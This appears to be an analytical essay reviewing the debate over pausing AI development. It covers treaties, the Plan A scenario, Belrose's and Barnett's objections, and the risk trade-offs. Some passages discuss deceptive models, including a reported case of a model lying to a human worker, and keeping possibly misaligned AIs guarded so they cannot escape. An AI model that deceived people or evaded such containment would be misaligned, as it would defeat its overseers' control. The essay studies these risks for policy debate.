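Elmore was asking for a worldwide moratorium that lasts until it is safe to proceed. Someone has to decide when that is, so in practice her moratorium needs a regulator. Her complaint that Alexander had borrowed his opponents' distinction between a pause and a regulatory pause follows from this. A commenter on the EA Forum made much the same point, arguing that the real question is what the law forbids by default. American law changed its default for new drugs in 1938, when it began requiring companies to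 show that a drug was safe before selling it.

The two proposals then differ only in what happens if nobody ever finds a way to align AI. Elmore asked Alexander to take this possibility seriously, and thought he had treated continued AI development as the default. Anyone who supports a Regulatory Pause should decide in advance whether they would accept a Total Stop if alignment were never solved.

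### What past treaties suggest

Most of these proposals depend on an international agreement. Monroe challenged others to name a powerful and profitable technology that governments had effectively banned, and got only CFCs and human cloning in reply. As the argument continued under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he compared a pause to every member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, promising to produce no oil in ten years' time. He said they could do it but the chance that they would was about zero. He added that Ukraine and Taiwan have reason to regret giving up nuclear arms. Manheim asked whether anyone had thought the nuclear non-proliferation treaty was plausible when governments first proposed it.

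They were partly talking about different countries. Treaties did little to stop the first nuclear powers from building huge arsenals, but did much more to keep other countries from building their own. A pause on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders, which is harder. But a nuclear weapon doesn't threaten its owner unless somebody uses it. If governments came to believe that an AI might escape its builders' control, they would have a reason to stop developing it that the nuclear powers never had.

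Belrose thought a global ban would almost certainly fail. Manheim replied that how it failed would matter, and that he could not think of many treaties that had backfired. He cited the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. It didn't prevent the Second World War, but he believed it still changed a great deal. Alexander agreed that it probably did more good than harm.

A reader of Alexander's blog later suggested the Treaty of Versailles as a possible example. The treaty restricted Germany's air force after the First World War but did not mention rockets, so Germany developed rockets. An AI treaty that limited only large training runs could similarly push talented people into algorithm research.

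After the debate, Manheim conceded that a moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought, but he still believed governments might agree to one because they like to preserve the status quo. He also accepted Barnett's estimate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by about a decade, which was longer than he had expected.

### Negotiating before committing

Alexander pointed out that governments can negotiate a treaty before settling this argument, and sign it only if enough other countries do. So China's likely refusal shouldn't stop them from trying, unless the negotiations would create so much momentum that America would sign a bad treaty anyway.

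Alexander returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a fictional supporter of a pause quotes PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger. Yudkowsky does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, and then everyone else. The supporter suggests that the US and Chinese governments agree now on a red line that would trigger a pause and on the safeguards that would end it. Companies could keep running their existing chatbots during the pause.

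Several readers complained that the opponent, who only repeats that a unilateral pause would be foolish, was a straw man. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 427* that he had explicitly said good objections existed, and was complaining that real debates rarely reached them. He admitted that the joke in the word "Every" had not come across.

The defence is reasonable, because the supporter does raise the serious objections, but he also answers them himself, with nobody there to reply. Support for stopping unilaterally is also not quite as rare as he says. Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, prefers that everyone stop together, but has written that she personally thinks even unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pauses.

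Readers supplied some of the missing replies. One argued that China might happily accept a pause because it is behind, then use the time to catch up in chip manufacturing. Another suspected that neither government would want strict inspections, since each would like to be able to cheat, and that they might deliberately negotiate weak ones.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed attempt at such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Alexander wrote some of it, though he is not a listed co-author, and he summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. It is a scenario about what should happen. In it, America makes only good decisions, but every other country pursues its own interests, including by cheating. The authors think China would agree because it also fears losing control of AI and would prefer an enforced tie to losing the race.

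Each side assumes the other will cheat if it can, so the agreement focuses on chips, which inspectors can find. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would jointly control that supply and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would then look for chips already in use. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to trace most of the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The chips they found would all go into licensed data centres, where each country could check what the other was running.

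If the world's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson found, the missing 1.5% equals the world's total from about three and a half years earlier. But China has only a fraction of the world's chips, so its hidden share would be much smaller. The authors calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

That is one reason the agreement has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Treaties also break down. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Once an ordinary university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors will no longer be able to find every machine that could be used to train one.

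Plan A therefore allows AI development to continue at first. In the early 2030s both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability, and in the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts. For up to ten years, a huge number of these AIs would work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while other AIs and humans watched them. Alexander accepts that they might not be fully aligned. The plan relies on their being too weak to escape careful guards, which he thinks is true of AIs at this level but not of a superintelligence. The plan also answers the problem of dangerous tests, provided the two governments can tell when to stop.

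The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) objects to agreements like this on the grounds that governments cannot verify frontier capability and that knowledge cannot be recalled once it has spread. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused the alarm.

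Plan A avoids part of this objection because inspectors would count chips and monitor what runs on them. But the limit both countries raise together is on capability, so they would still need to agree on how to measure it. And an unpublished algorithm that doubled what a chip can do would also double the value of every hidden chip.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a Total Stop with a Regulatory Pause. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover systems already in use. The same difficulty with definitions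 led Larsen to leave the criteria to an agency. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

The US and Chinese governments both rejected the September 2026 calls to slow down, so no agreement like Plan A is close. Alexander's fictional supporter had allowed for this, and hoped the two countries would at least prepare a framework to use if a frightening incident changed their minds. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, which is a long time to wait after such an incident. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations now working on it.

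## The case against any pause, and Alexander's verdict

Some participants in the 2023 debate opposed any pause, a position Alexander calls No Pause. Belrose made the fullest case for it in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which lists ten things she expected to happen if campaigners persuaded one or more Western countries to pause.

### What Belrose expected from a partial pause

She predicts that some work would move out of regulators' reach. Developers in a pausing country could rent chips abroad and train models over the internet, leaving no local data centre for regulators to close. The researchers who cared least about safety could join foreign labs, perhaps remotely. Governments outside the pause would see a chance to get ahead and promote their own AI industries. The work would continue, with less careful people doing more of it. Enforcement would also get harder every year as chips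 became cheaper and smaller.

Belrose argued that a pause would also hinder careful researchers. She thinks alignment research and research that makes AI more capable are almost inseparable, so she expected governments to require approval for safety work, causing delays like the FDA's in medicine. Companies that obeyed the law would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. They might build models that have fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. This would distort research in ways that are hard to predict.

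Belrose also thought a pause would end badly. The question of when to lift it would become a culture-war issue that had little to do with the state of safety research. The pausing countries would quarrel over the decision, perhaps violently. As those outside the pause caught up, pressure would grow to lift all the limits at once, which is the worst way to end a pause if unused computing power has built up. A pausing country might also decide to attack its rivals before they got too far. She quoted Yudkowsky's advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

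Stein-Perlman answered the list point by point in the comments. He thought many of the problems came from setting the limit too low. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. He argued that if dangerous AI would take 10^30, a limit of 10^23 would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake the United States, whereas a limit of 10^28 would probably avoid these problems and would still delay the danger. He suggested starting at around 10^26 and doubling the limit every year, which by autumn 2026 would have allowed training runs about 40 times the size of GPT-4's.

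He also thought regulators would measure training compute, which is harder to game than the number of parameters, and he saw no reason why most safety research would need approval. These seem like good answers on loopholes and safety research, but he had less to say about relocation. Much depended on how long China would need to catch up, which he wished somebody knew.

### A pause that works

Most of Belrose's list assumes that some countries stay out, but she would oppose a pause even if every country joined. She thinks an effective global ban would very likely need some form of global government, which might become a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. She puts the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if a global pause works.

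Manheim objected that this lumped an ordinary treaty with inspections together with something much more dangerous, a new world body with military powers to stop chip production. He added that governments had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating anything like the world of *1984*. Belrose replied that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but that more would probably be needed.

Her conclusion follows from her estimate that existential risk from failed alignment is only 1 to 2%. On her estimate, even a perfect pause would remove a small risk and create a much larger risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone could accept her estimate of tyranny, count tyranny as no better than extinction, and still want the pause, but Alexander could not, because he puts the chance at about 20%.

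### Whether well-behaved models are aligned

Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. Users could trick it into saying harmful things, but people can trick the best humans too. She expected this success to continue because neural networks are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number in them, which nobody can do with the neurons in a brain.

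Models are trained with an algorithm called gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the model's score, makes the changes, and repeats the process many times. Belrose thought a model could almost never trick this algorithm, because it favours simple solutions. A secret plan to kill the user would complicate the network without improving its score, so training would tend to remove the plan.

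Rafael Harth, the commenter who objected that training only gets a model to play a nicer character, was asking why the model behaves well. A model that wants to help people and a model that helps them only as a means to something else could get the same score. Belrose answered that "internalizing" a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, which researchers can test. Harth asked what would happen if future AI were dangerous for reasons that current systems don't show. Belrose replied that without a specific reason to expect this, "anyone can come up with any nonsense they like".

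Alexander credits the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes with the same objection as Harth, but Byrnes's main target was the white-box argument. He compared a trained network to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Researchers can see all of it, but they spend months working out what parts of it do. Belrose replied that gradient descent works without anyone understanding the network, and that she thought this was enough. (Byrnes was weakly against a pause himself.)

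Another commenter, Tom McGrath, suggested checking whether models deceive people clumsily before they learn to do it well. Joe Collman replied that such experiments could show that deception happens, and noted that evaluators had already got a model to lie to a human worker. He was much more pessimistic about using experiments to rule deception out, since a fix for one kind of deception in one setting may not work for others. Tests like McGrath's could settle much of the argument between Belrose and Harth if the first deceptive models are clumsy, but they would find nothing if those models are already good at deception.

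### Pauses that don't end

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but he worried that governments wouldn't keep it brief. He thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that they would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. They could ban it openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it.

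Barnett gave precedents for each. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 and in 1963 signed a treaty against tests above ground, and many countries have banned human cloning and show no sign of lifting the bans. Germany announced a three-month halt at some of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually abandoned nuclear power. New reactors remained legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990. Barnett acknowledged that other moratoriums had ended quickly, including biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

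He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. He doubted that companies required to prove this could do so even in decades. Governments might also become more afraid to lift a pause the longer it lasted, because of the compute overhang.

The precedents are weaker than they look. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. France and China refused to sign it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, so its decision after Fukushima revived an old plan. A restriction can last for decades when powerful countries lose little by it, but they would lose a great deal by giving up advanced AI.

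Barnett made this point himself. A country that broke the agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined, and governments haven't managed to get rid of tax havens, even though those gain far less. Training would also keep getting cheaper. He thought training a human-level AI might eventually take only 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, he estimated that hardware progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what researchers say and publish.

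So he thought a long pause would either collapse, with a sudden jump in AI capability, or require something like a global police state. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but he did not think the evidence for a catastrophe was strong enough to justify creating a police state. He was more sympathetic to licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies.

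### Pope on loyal machines

Pope worried about who would control AI. A ruler or a company today needs the cooperation of many people, who have minds and rights of their own. Developers can choose everything an AI sees, test it thousands of times and alter it directly, and it has no right to refuse. Pope therefore expected AI to let the rich and powerful buy intelligence that is loyal to them. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough to read a population's messages and pick out forbidden opinions.

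This isn't really an argument for No Pause, since Pope thought AI concentrates power by default. He judged regulations by whether they made that concentration worse. A pause that applied equally to all the leading labs would probably help, because other labs could catch up, while pausing only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. He especially feared an approval agency with broad discretion. Politicians would fight to control it, and its officials would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment. He wanted such an agency to rule only on narrowly defined safety concerns.

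His worry also depends on AI being easy to control. People who expect alignment to fail have less reason to fear a dictator with an army of loyal AIs, because they doubt the AIs would stay loyal.

### Alexander on dictatorship and decline

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorships. He argued that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work, and gave the Kyoto climate treaty and the United Nations as examples. Ordinary people may dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to change their minds once the ban interfered with their laptops and gaming computers.

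This is a reasonable answer to Belrose's 30 to 40%, and it explains why Alexander could consider a pause that her estimate would rule out. It is a weaker answer to Barnett, because if voters won't tolerate strict enforcement, a long pause is likely to collapse, which was the other outcome he feared.

Alexander was more worried about what would happen without AI. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. If nobody ever built it, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that within 100 years humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He thought engineered diseases were the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out, and otherwise expected stagnation, falling birth rates and increasingly bad government to impoverish the world. He expected these problems to take a few generations to become critical, and thought technology would change everything before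 then.

A pause only postpones AI, so the fact that 20% is less than 50% doesn't show that companies should build it as fast as they can. Those figures compare building AI now with never building it. Suppose the other dangers are equally likely to strike in any year, safe AI would remove them all, and decline is as bad as extinction. A delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI below the level in the last column.

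| Length of delay | Chance of disaster from other causes during the delay | Risk from AI must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 30 years | 18.8% | 1.5% |

A one-year pause is worth it if it reduces the risk from AI even slightly, but a 30-year pause would have to remove nearly all of that risk, and beyond about 32 years no reduction is enough. The early years of a pause should add even less risk than this arithmetic assumes, since Alexander expects the other problems to build up slowly. He reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much risk of social collapse.

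### How long a pause could last

Alexander was partly reassured because he thought any pause would have to end. The forecasting tool he used gave a date of 2040, or 2070 at the latest if he severely restricted computing power. It was probably an interactive model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Alexander had written about Davidson's work that June. The model projects when chips, spending and better algorithms will together be enough to automate all human mental work. Algorithms keep improving even when chips are restricted, which is presumably why he couldn't push the date past 2070. The 2040 date now looks late. By July 2026 Alexander was worrying about an uncontrolled leap in AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

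Alexander wasn't completely reassured. He thought people a century ago would have said that only a "hypercompetent police state" could stop Californians from building houses, yet California had effectively done it with ordinary rules. He thought governments might be able to stop AI in the same way.

Barnett disagreed in an email that Alexander printed with the post. He wrote that when the US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, many people did worry that it would lead to this. They would have called it an intrusive expansion of government, and they would have been right. He also thought a ban on AI was far more radical because it could allow no exceptions, since banning AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. He thought it made little sense for Alexander to take the decline of civilisation seriously but dismiss the possibility that governments would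 try, clumsily, to ban AI worldwide.

Alexander replied that a law can be possible and still surprise people, as it would if the United States legally taxed the middle class at 99%. Reasoning from the details of AI, he did not think governments could hold it back for decades just by making it annoying to build, but they had done this to other things so often that he had to say "maybe". Progress might become so slow that civilisation lost the ability to advance before anyone could train a dangerous AI on a laptop. He thought this more likely than a global police state, unless an AI did something like launching nuclear weapons and governments overreacted.

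Barnett's point about exceptions seems logically right to me. A new house in Nevada doesn't undermine a ban on building houses in California, but a model trained in Switzerland could undermine a pause elsewhere because anyone can copy it.

Elmore criticised Alexander from the other side, for treating AI development as the default. She particularly wanted him to consider a future without alignment because he expected civilisation to decline without AI. If nobody can align AI, building it may mean almost certain disaster, and even a 50% chance of decline would be better. Alexander's 20% presumably includes some chance that nobody can. But a long pause might be the only safe way to find out, and he leaves out that benefit when he compares the two risks.

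### The verdict

Alexander ended up "willing to consider trying a Regulatory or Surgical Pause". He wanted a strong pause if its supporters could get other countries to cooperate, and otherwise a weaker one "calculated not to put us behind hostile countries". He didn't entirely trust the government to handle this well, but he wanted to see its plan before rejecting it.

Alexander's verdict was cautious. He was willing to consider a pause but didn't call for one, and he didn't choose between the two kinds. But he didn't accept Belrose's view that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good.

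In 2023, dangers other than AI had mainly made Alexander hesitate about pausing, but in *Introducing Plan A* he used them to decide how long a pause should be. He listed nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling fertility and worsening politics, and wrote that he worried little about any of them compared with dangerous AI in five years. But as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the other risks rise, until the delay has lasted too long. He thought this alone would justify waiting "decades and not centuries".

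He had also moved a little towards Barnett. He now wrote that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, and he preferred a plan that would finish before either became necessary. He thought the hurry would mostly end once fully aligned AIs could prevent a nuclear war or a coup. He would then give them until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, if they needed that long.

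### Whether a stop would become permanent

People were still arguing about this in November 2026. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) called the risk of stopping AI and then not restarting for an extremely long time "low". She compared people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argued that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable, and thought the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little.

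Wolajacy took the other side and expects a pause to cause an AI winter. Investors might well stay away for years, but they returned after losing interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

Barnett's nuclear examples are harder for Grace to answer, because Germans and Americans never forgot that nuclear power existed. But they could use coal and gas instead, and advanced AI may have no such substitute. The wealth that Barnett expected to tempt countries into cheating would also tempt them to lift the ban. A stop could easily last a decade or two longer than it should, but it would last forever only if every powerful country kept turning that wealth down.
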